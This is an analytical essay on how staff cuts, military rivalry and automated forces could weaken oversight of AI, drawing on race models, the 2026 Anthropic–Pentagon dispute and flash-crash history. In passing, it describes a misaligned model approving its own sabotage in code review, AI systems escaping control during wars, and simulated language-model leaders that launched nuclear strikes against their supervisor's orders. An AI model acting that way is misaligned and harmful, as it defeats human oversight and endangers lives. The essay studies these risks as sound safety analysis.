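Revealing a danger takes only one person, so leaks should survive deeper staff cuts than strikes would. Suppose that each employee who knows about a danger has a 1% chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. With 500 employees who know, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99%. With 50 it falls to about 40%, and with five to about 5%. A company could therefore replace many of its researchers without weakening this check much, then lose most of it in the last few rounds of cuts.

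Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to what their employees have, according to Bodkin and colleagues. These evaluators could report a danger even if few employees remained, but they could not stop the work by refusing to do it.

Employees don't always use their power to strengthen oversight. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which was supposed to hold managers to account, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. Staff who own shares in a company may also have a financial reason to stay quiet about its mistakes.

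### Whether AI could do the checking

Losing human reviewers matters less if they were never very good at catching mistakes. In 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protected a large share of the world's websites. A programmer had introduced it about two years earlier, and the colleague who reviewed the change missed it. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), which drew on experience at Microsoft, reported that only about 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect.

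AI can review far more work than people can. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change to its code, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI went from reviewing about 19% of changes to reviewing 84%. AI can also help people review work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. In the Norwegian trial, less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI, compared with 31.9% without it.

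He and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how good AI reviewers would have to be. Suppose that one change in 1,000 is dangerous and that a person who reads it notices the danger 30% of the time. If there are 1,000 changes and people read 89% of them, the expected number of dangerous changes they miss is

1 − 0.89 × 0.3 = 0.73.

If there are 3,100 changes and people read 68%, they miss

3.1 × (1 − 0.68 × 0.3) = 2.47.

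Most of the increase comes from the larger number of changes. Even if people had still read 89% of them, they would have missed 2.27 dangerous changes. To keep the number missed from rising, AI reviewers would have to catch about 90% of the dangerous changes they checked, allowing for those they already reviewed at the start.

This assumes that AI is as likely to catch dangers that people miss as dangers that people notice. A model that reviews its own code may overlook the same fault twice, and a misaligned model might deliberately approve its own sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding until somebody shows that AI review is adequate. That seems a sensible precaution, although nobody has shown that human review is adequate either.

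Overseeing AI could also employ more people. The economist David Autor argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that automating some tasks makes the remaining human tasks, including those that need judgement, more valuable. The company that He and colleagues studied ended up with 50% more reviewers than it started with. If this happened widely, hiring people to check AI would reduce both unemployment and the risk of losing control.

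Employers will pay for reviewers only if preventing mistakes saves the company more than the reviewers' wages. A software company loses customers when its product crashes, so it has good reason to look for ordinary faults. But much of the damage from losing control of an AI system might fall on people who were never its customers, which would give the company far less reason to pay someone to prevent it.

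## How military rivalry weakens AI safety and speeds up automation

A company that tests its AI thoroughly may lose customers to one that doesn't. A government may fear that thorough testing will make it lose a war, which gives it a stronger reason to test less. Military rivalry could also speed up automation, because a country that slows automation to protect jobs risks falling behind one that doesn't. If both claims are right, military rivalry contributes to both job loss and loss of control.

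### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

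In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Military rivalry raises e, since a government that expects a rival to use AI to dominate it will have a much higher e than a company that expects to lose some sales.

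Take two teams that know nothing about their own capability or each other's, and let μ be 1. Suppose both have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d, and beating the rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now less safe, which costs it d/2. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

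d × s × e = d/2, so s = 1/(2e).

If e is 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. These choices are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. Both would be better off if they agreed to take every precaution, since each would still win half the time, but either team could then gain by secretly cutting its safety a little.

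Now suppose that both teams know that team A's capability is 0.7 and team B's is 0.4, and e is still 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.2, and B could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.2. B would do so because it gets nothing if A wins. A therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead in capability, so that B could only draw level by taking no precautions at all. The chance of disaster is now 70%. If B's capability were 0.65, A's lead would be only 0.05, so A would cut its safety to 0.05 and the chance of disaster would be 95%.

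The table shows the chance of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities, when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case. Extra teams usually increase it, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner of a large field is then likely to be skilled enough to win without skimping on safety. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a case in which everyone would be better off not knowing.

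The percentages mean very little. They depend heavily on how much skill matters compared with cutting corners (μ), which nobody has measured for real AI development. If μ were 2 instead of 1, the 50% in the first row would fall to zero.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found it unacceptable to lag behind a rival. A simple model shows how a reasonable official could accept such a risk. Suppose that careful work gives a government a 40% chance of winning with no risk of disaster, while hurried work gives it a 60% chance if disaster is avoided. Suppose also that the government considers a rival's success half as good as its own, and a disaster worth nothing. Careful work is then worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and hurried work without a disaster is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The government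 would therefore accept a chance of disaster of up to 12.5%, since 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7.

### Why secrecy may make a race worse

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a later model, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), that changes the conclusion about ignorance. In this model, two companies choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. They can go on racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep holding back.

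The two models' results probably differ because each team in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model chooses its level of safety only once. In a longer race, one side can hold back as long as the other does too, but this works only if each can see what the other is doing. The later model seems more realistic, because AI companies release new systems every few months and can react to one another. It also suggests that inspections between rival states would reduce the danger, whereas the 2013 model could be read as an argument against them.

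The 2013 model also leaves out research that makes AI safer over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays within the range that researchers know how to control. Safety research widens this range, while general progress brings AI closer to its limit. Suppose researchers need three years to learn how to control a certain kind of system. Developers would normally take four years to build it, which leaves enough time, but if a race cuts this to two, the system arrives a year before researchers can control it. A race can therefore make AI more dangerous even if no developer cuts its safety budget.

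A developer's incentive to be careful also depends on who would be harmed by a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careful developers spend resources on safety at every step, while careless ones move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out only their own gains. That risk gives developers a selfish reason for caution, which would be much weaker if the disaster mostly harmed other people.

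People seem to take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced to develop technology, either safely or unsafely. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a president would behave in a crisis, but the result fits the 2013 model, in which less capable teams take fewer precautions.

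### Smaller wars and loss of control

Most research on AI and war concerns great powers such as the United States and China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) covers wars that are not between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a smaller state. These wars are common. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

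They hypothesize that more wars of this kind would increase the expected harm from loss of control. They call this the most speculative part of their work and describe three pathways instead of giving numbers, which they think would be falsely precise.

The most straightforward way military rivalry weakens AI safety is hasty deployment. An army that is short of time and soldiers may connect AI to its command, supply and intelligence systems before testing it properly. For example, a general whose front is collapsing might adopt supply-planning software after a week of trials instead of a year. This argument holds only if safety measures reduce speed or performance, since an army would otherwise have no reason to skip them, and if commanders fear defeat more than they fear a misaligned system.

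War may also lead governments to give AI wider permissions. A long conflict uses up money and staff, so AI may take over work in intelligence, coordination and decision-making from officials. If the system is misaligned, access to military messages would help it understand its situation, and authority to issue orders would let it act on its hidden goals. Signs of trouble could go unnoticed for longer if nobody had to approve its actions. Kempkey and colleagues think this argument is strongest for fragile states in long wars. An employer weakens oversight in a similar way when it dismisses the people who could check its AI, though in this case the war causes the shortage of staff.

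AI might instead make a weak government better able to supervise its machines, by improving its records, helping departments coordinate and reducing corruption. Kempkey and colleagues think this depends on whether AI mostly helps officials or replaces them, but they consider this benefit even more speculative than the danger.

In their remaining pathway, war makes a loss of control harder to detect and correct. Leaders who believe an early lead in AI will decide the war may commit to systems that are very hard to remove later. Many different AI systems may also interact on the battlefield and fail together in ways no one could have predicted from testing each alone. Outsiders might not hear about the failure, or might be unable to tell a rogue system from an enemy attack. Even if they understood what had happened, they might lack the legal authority or a safe way to reach the machines and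 switch them off. Satellite images and AI analysis of public information could make failures easier to see but would not make them easier to stop.

All three pathways require smaller armies and armed groups to get hold of AI capable enough to escape control. They might download models that companies publish openly, or gain access to new systems that great powers test in other people's wars. Simpler technology has already spread to armed groups. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels, for example, rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. But Kempkey and colleagues point out that conflicts have so far passed on human skill, such as how to fly a drone in combat, rather than advanced AI.

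They also aren't sure that these wars add much to the pressure that AI companies and governments already feel in peacetime. If armies everywhere are giving AI more authority because it is getting better, wars and risky deployments could increase together without one causing the other. Kempkey and colleagues assess the pathways separately, which would understate the danger if the pathways reinforce one another and overstate it if they all depend on the same spread of AI.

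### Anthropic's two decisions in February 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous AI, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version in force from 24 February 2026 omits that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

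The rewrite makes caution depend on the size of the leader's lead, which is very close to what the 2013 model predicts when teams know one another's capabilities. But the rivals were other companies, so the rewrite is evidence about commercial competition rather than military rivalry. Anthropic still paused some of its work after incidents later in the year, so the rewrite did not rule out all restraint.

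On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, about a demand that the company refused. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the dispute arose. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see how the defence department used Claude.

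In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight without human control, given how serious a mistake could be. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth ordered the department to include the "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts and called for replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

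At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or he might use a wartime production law to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

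Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate order by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. The majority also thought the law behind this order could apply even if Anthropic meant no harm, but the dissenting judge disagreed.

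In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the court would agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. The California ruling still blocks the broader restrictions, but the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own contracts. The department has stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

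### What the dispute says about military pressure

Hegseth's remark about other vendors is the clearest sign of the problem in the race model. If a customer can replace a careful supplier with a less demanding one, the careful supplier loses money and may not change what the customer does. Anthropic told the courts that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Other AI companies considering similar limits will know this.

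War seems to have made it harder to challenge the department. When Anthropic asked the appeals court to suspend the order in April, the judges refused partly because they didn't want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. This gives some support to Kempkey and colleagues' argument about hasty deployment, because a court that might have slowed the government down in peacetime had a reason not to intervene.

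However, neither court found that the department had deployed an unsafe system, and it is not clear that military rivalry caused the dispute. The California court thought the government wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised it. The appeals court rejected this and concluded that the government issued the order because Anthropic refused a contract term, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Neither explanation requires a foreign rival. The department also gave up a model that its own head had praised, so it seems to have cared more about who controlled the model than about having the best technology.

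Statements from the White House show more directly that officials don't want to slow down. In September 2026 Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). But a president may want rapid progress for economic growth as well as military power. The administration also agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. The accord is voluntary, so companies can ignore it if they find it too burdensome.

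### Military money and labour-saving machines

The same AI model can help an intelligence analyst and replace an insurance clerk. A government that wants the best AI for its armed forces therefore has a reason not to tax or restrict companies whose products also displace office workers. If it feared falling behind, it might oppose even a temporary slowdown meant to give people time to find other jobs.

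This argument is mostly about what governments would refuse to do. Military spending probably explains little of the office automation so far. Anthropic's defence agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, whereas the largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, mainly because they hope to sell AI to businesses and consumers.

Armed forces have had more influence on automation in factories. In the late 1940s the US Air Force wanted aircraft parts with shapes that were hard to cut by hand, so it paid to develop numerically controlled machine tools, which follow coded instructions instead of a machinist's movements. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated one in 1952. Few companies wanted such expensive machines at first, so the Air Force bought more than 100 for its contractors.

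In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that military money also affected which kind of automation won. Numerical control competed with a method that recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back, which kept the machinist at the centre of the work. Noble thought managers preferred numerical control partly because it moved decisions from the factory floor to the office. This may overstate their interest in controlling workers, because numerical control could also make parts that the other method could not. Either way, military money created a market for a labour-saving machine before private companies would pay for one. The machines did not cause mass unemployment, and they still needed people to program and set them up.

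The US Navy is now helping to pay for a much larger project of the same sort, a highly automated factory in Alabama that will make parts for nuclear submarines. The manufacturer Hadrian opened it in March 2026 with $900 million from the Navy and $1.5 billion from private investors, according to the US Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026). The Pentagon is also considering a loan of up to $15 billion for a dozen automated factories, according to ProPublica reporting summarised in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

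Hadrian, however, plans to increase its staff from 700 to 2,000 within a year, and says its software helps with a shortage of skilled workers, according to Manufacturing Dive. If nobody was available to do the work, automating it did not displace anyone. But the software is also meant to train technicians in 30 days or less, and a worker with a month's training is easier to replace than a machinist with years of experience. Automation could therefore weaken workers' bargaining power even while it creates jobs.

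### Whether war makes commanders more careful

Commanders have good reasons to resist hasty automation. A weapon might attack its own side, and soldiers won't rely on equipment they don't trust. Kempkey and colleagues accept that war could make leaders more cautious about new AI, because a failure during a battle might lose it. The US Army was cautious with the three armed ground robots, called SWORDS, that it sent to Iraq in 2007. The robots never fired their guns in combat, reportedly in part because of worries that they might move unexpectedly.

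The Soviet army was much less patient in 1941. As German tanks advanced on Moscow, it sent dogs carrying explosives to run under them. It had reportedly trained the dogs with Soviet tanks, which smelled of diesel, whereas German tanks smelled of petrol. Some of the dogs ran towards Soviet vehicles or back to their own trenches. AI systems can similarly learn goals that nobody intended. The contrast between the two armies suggests that the danger of defeat may do more than war itself to make armies take risks. The US Army could leave three robots idle in Iraq, while the Soviet Union was fighting for survival. This fits the experiment in which people who were falling behind took more risks.

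Predictability can also mean different things to a commander and an AI developer. The Defense Department worried that Claude might refuse an order, while Anthropic worried that it might carry one out badly. At a hearing in May 2026, one appeals judge called the model "unpredictable" and another called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of this kind. An army that removed every model likely to refuse orders could still be left with models that made fatal mistakes. Demanding predictable weapons will protect against loss of control only if commanders test for both refusals and mistakes.

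To find out which effect is stronger, researchers could compare how long armies test AI systems, and what they let those systems do, before and after a war begins. They would also need to study armies at peace, which are probably giving AI more authority too. If an army at war cut testing from twelve months to six, while a similar army at peace cut it from twelve to nine, only three of the six lost months could be due to the war. Comparing armies that were winning with armies that were losing would show whether desperation explains the change.

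Researchers would also have to check whether careful testing and restrictions make military AI slower or less effective. Much of the argument depends on this, because commanders would have little reason to choose unsafe systems if safer ones worked just as well. Researchers would have to check separately whether systems with less testing and wider permissions act without authorisation more often, because deploying a system hurriedly does not necessarily mean losing control of it.

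Armies keep most of these records secret. The Anthropic dispute is unusually well documented because the company sued, but the government's entire written justification was a four-page memorandum.

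## How automated forces can turn errors into escalation

An army that deploys AI in a hurry will probably field more faulty systems, but most faults in war don't escalate. If a radar operator mistakes a flock of birds for a missile, for example, a colleague can catch the mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that automated forces could remove such human checks on both sides. An error might then set off a "flash war", in which attacks and counter-attacks follow one another too quickly for people to intervene.

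No flash war has ever happened, so the evidence comes from accidents with older weapons, a stock market crash, games, and recent wars in which people still gave the orders.

### From a false reading to an exchange of fire

An automated weapon can fail at any point in the control loop that Barrett and colleagues describe. A sensor can detect something that isn't there, the software can misinterpret a true reading, and a correction can arrive too late. They add that a system may become dangerous even if every AI in it works exactly as its developers trained it.

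Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq illustrate how an error can begin to escalate. A US Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Within days, another Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. The exchange ended there because both sides belonged to the same coalition and their commanders could talk to each other.

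If the two sides had been enemies, the F-16's missile might have triggered automatic return fire. The system firing back would not need to make a mistake, because it would be detecting a real attack. Since only the first step in the escalation requires an error, better sensors would make a flash war less likely to begin but would do little to end one.

Suppose that people need ten minutes to notice what is happening and stop it, and that each attack has a probability q of bringing a reply. If there is time for n replies before people step in, the expected number is

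q + q² + … + qⁿ.

When each reply takes five minutes, n is 2. When it takes ten seconds, n is 60. All these numbers are invented.

| Chance that an attack brings a reply | Expected replies at five minutes each | Expected replies at ten seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 9 |
| 100% | 2 | 60 |

Speed matters little if the systems often hold their fire, but enormously if they always respond. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario similar to the bottom row, in which armies program fixed "red lines" into millions of drones. Each automatic response crosses a more serious line on the other side, until nearly everyone is dead. The scenario is speculative, and it assumes that no government builds in a reason to hold back.

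### The crash of 6 May 2010

The usual comparison for a flash war is the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by two US regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs the crash almost second by second. The crash centred on E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows an index of large US companies.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts an automated sale of 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
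| 2:41 to 2:44 pm | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, sell about 2,000 contracts they have just bought, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 pm | These traders' computers trade more than 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but add only about 200 to what they hold |
| 2:45:28 pm | The futures exchange automatically stops trading for five seconds |
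| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to recover |
| 3:00 pm | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, explains that the program behind the original sale sold contracts at a rate equal to 9% of the trading in the previous minute, regardless of the price. Its own sales added to the trading, so it sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size, handled partly by people, took more than five hours.

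The danger of such a rule depends on how other traders behave. If each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the next minute, the program responds by selling another 0.09 × m contracts. If m is 1, each round of extra selling is less than a tenth of the one before, and the selling soon dies out. If m is 12, each round is 8% larger than the last, and the selling accelerates until the program runs out of contracts or something stops it. A rule that was harmless in a quiet market could therefore become dangerous because other people's programs had started reselling the contracts to one another.

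The 2010 flash crash did not require any computer to break down. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, found that high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on previous days and did not cause the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the market, partly by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. Five years after the crash, despite the regulators' account and complete records of every trade, people were still arguing about what had caused it. A government under attack would have only minutes to work out what had happened, and it would not have the enemy's records.

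### What could halt an exchange of fire

The five-second halt seems to have ended the fall in the futures market. SEC and CFTC (2010) dated the start of the rebound to the halt. Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that the halt was meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a set level. These orders work much like red lines in a weapon's software.

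The exchange could halt trading for everyone at once, and a pause of a few seconds gave nobody much of an advantage. Exchanges also cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices that afternoon. Opposing militaries have no equivalent authority that can halt both sides at once, and a missile strike cannot be undone.

Pausing separately may work less well than pausing together. During the crash, many trading firms' computers detected the wild prices and stopped trading on their own. That was sensible for each firm, but it left so few buyers that shares in some well-known companies briefly sold for a penny. An army that paused its weapons while its enemy kept firing would be much worse off, so each side would want the other to pause first.

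Direct contact between commanders is the closest thing enemies have to a mechanism for halting a fight. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 with jets, missiles and large numbers of drones. On 10 May, a senior Pakistani officer phoned his Indian counterpart at 3:35 pm, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 pm. In the 85 minutes between the call and the ceasefire, two automated systems that each responded to an attack within ten seconds could exchange 510 attacks.

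A government could also let its machines shoot down incoming missiles, where seconds matter, but require a person to approve any attack on enemy territory. This would usually break the loop, because destroying a missile gives the enemy nothing new to retaliate against. It would not have prevented the loss of the Tornado, because an air-defence system shot it down.

People sometimes use the extra time well. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an AI in his place could have started a nuclear war. An AI might have done so if its programmers had told it to trust the satellites, though they could also have given it Petrov's rule.

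Speed can also leave people less time before they turn to more destructive weapons. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that a country afraid of losing a fast conventional war might use nuclear weapons early, but it also allows that autonomous systems could help a country gain time. Some governments may not want that time, however. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that nuclear threats may be more believable when an automated system backs them, because people have less control over it. A leader who wanted to deter an attack could therefore have a reason to remove the human control that would allow people to stop one.

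### What AI has done in recent wars

In the wars of the 2020s, AI has mostly found and ranked targets or steered weapons towards targets that people had chosen. Evidence that a machine selected and attacked someone by itself is much weaker.

The best-known claim of this kind, about the 2020 attack on retreating troops in Libya, rests on a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, quoted in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022). According to the report, the attackers used drones or autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. This describes what the weapon could do, but does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose its own target that day or killed anyone.

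In Ukraine, software often takes over at the end of an attack. After a pilot picks a vehicle on a video screen, the drone steers itself to the target if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

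Finding targets is harder for the software. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, said that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026). Manufacturers have an interest in praising their products, so this admission is more credible than most of their claims. The low detection rate may also explain why Ukrainian pilots still choose what to hit.

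The main allegations about Gaza concern Lavender, an Israeli system that Grey and Segerie describe as scoring residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Such accounts draw on an April 2024 report in +972 Magazine, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each name, and that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If these figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked roughly 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

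Grey and Segerie go further and write that Lavender "automated execution" once people had set the thresholds. The officers' allegations do not support this, because in their accounts people approved each target, however carelessly. A twenty-second approval may protect a civilian no better than none, but a flash war requires weapons that fire without human approval.

The US war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, involved AI on a larger scale. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar, drone video and intercepted messages. Maven also identified which unit could best strike a target and proposed the route and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, helped to rank targets. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours,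 though analysts had prepared many of them long before.

One of those first-day strikes hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound. An analyst had noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

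People disagree about how much AI was to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted former officials who blamed the people who kept the target lists and thought AI might have caught the error by comparing old and new satellite images. Months later, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found that faulty intelligence, old images and heavy reliance on AI all contributed. Some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

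Both accounts could be true, since people made the original mistake and then relied on a machine to catch it. The Pentagon has not published the investigation, and in October officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. US commanders insist that people made the final decisions, and nothing in the reporting contradicts this. The strike is strong evidence that fast targeting can kill civilians by mistake. The war had already begun and no enemy system responded automatically to the error, so the strike is not evidence that machines can start a war.

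### Trust in the machine

Human approval can stop an error only if the person is willing to disagree with the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when there is good reason to doubt it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for it. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

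People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this over-trust levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short training course could increase over-trust before longer training reduced it. But the participants were members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong. An officer who might kill someone on their own side, or die by waiting too long, could behave differently.

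Time pressure probably matters as much as knowledge. Officials quoted by Bloomberg said that at Minab, the order for an overwhelming first attack left staff less time to finalise the targets. The military had also cut the number of people whose job was to protect civilians. Someone who has a minute to check a target, rather than an hour, can do little except accept or reject the computer's answer without looking for details such as a playground in the satellite image.

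People also make fatal errors when the machine is right. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. A more automated ship might not have fired. In an exchange between two armies, people may be worth keeping in control because they are slow and can decide to stop, but the case for doing so can't rest on their judging situations more accurately than machines.

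### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In the best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight such countries, all run by the same model, respond to one another over 14 simulated days. Another model worked out the consequences of their actions. Some runs began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

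*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear strikes were rare. Those models are now very old, but the paper also reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in 12 newer ones. Some of these launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and models with better reasoning were no safer.

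Neither result shows whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving 214 national security experts, working in teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then having language models play the same teams. There was considerable agreement between the models' overall choices and the experts', but the models could be more aggressive and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. When the models simulated discussions between team members, the members all agreed with one another.

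The simulated advisers' failure to disagree may matter more than the aggression. In a group of real advisers, one person's objection can stop a bad decision. A model that simulates advisers who all agree gives its user the impression that several people have considered a plan when nobody has.

Payne's experiment used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On every turn, each side chose an action without seeing the other's. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a model could announce one action and take another.

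Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides when it played itself. The table shows the share of those sides on which the model went at least as far as the listed action.

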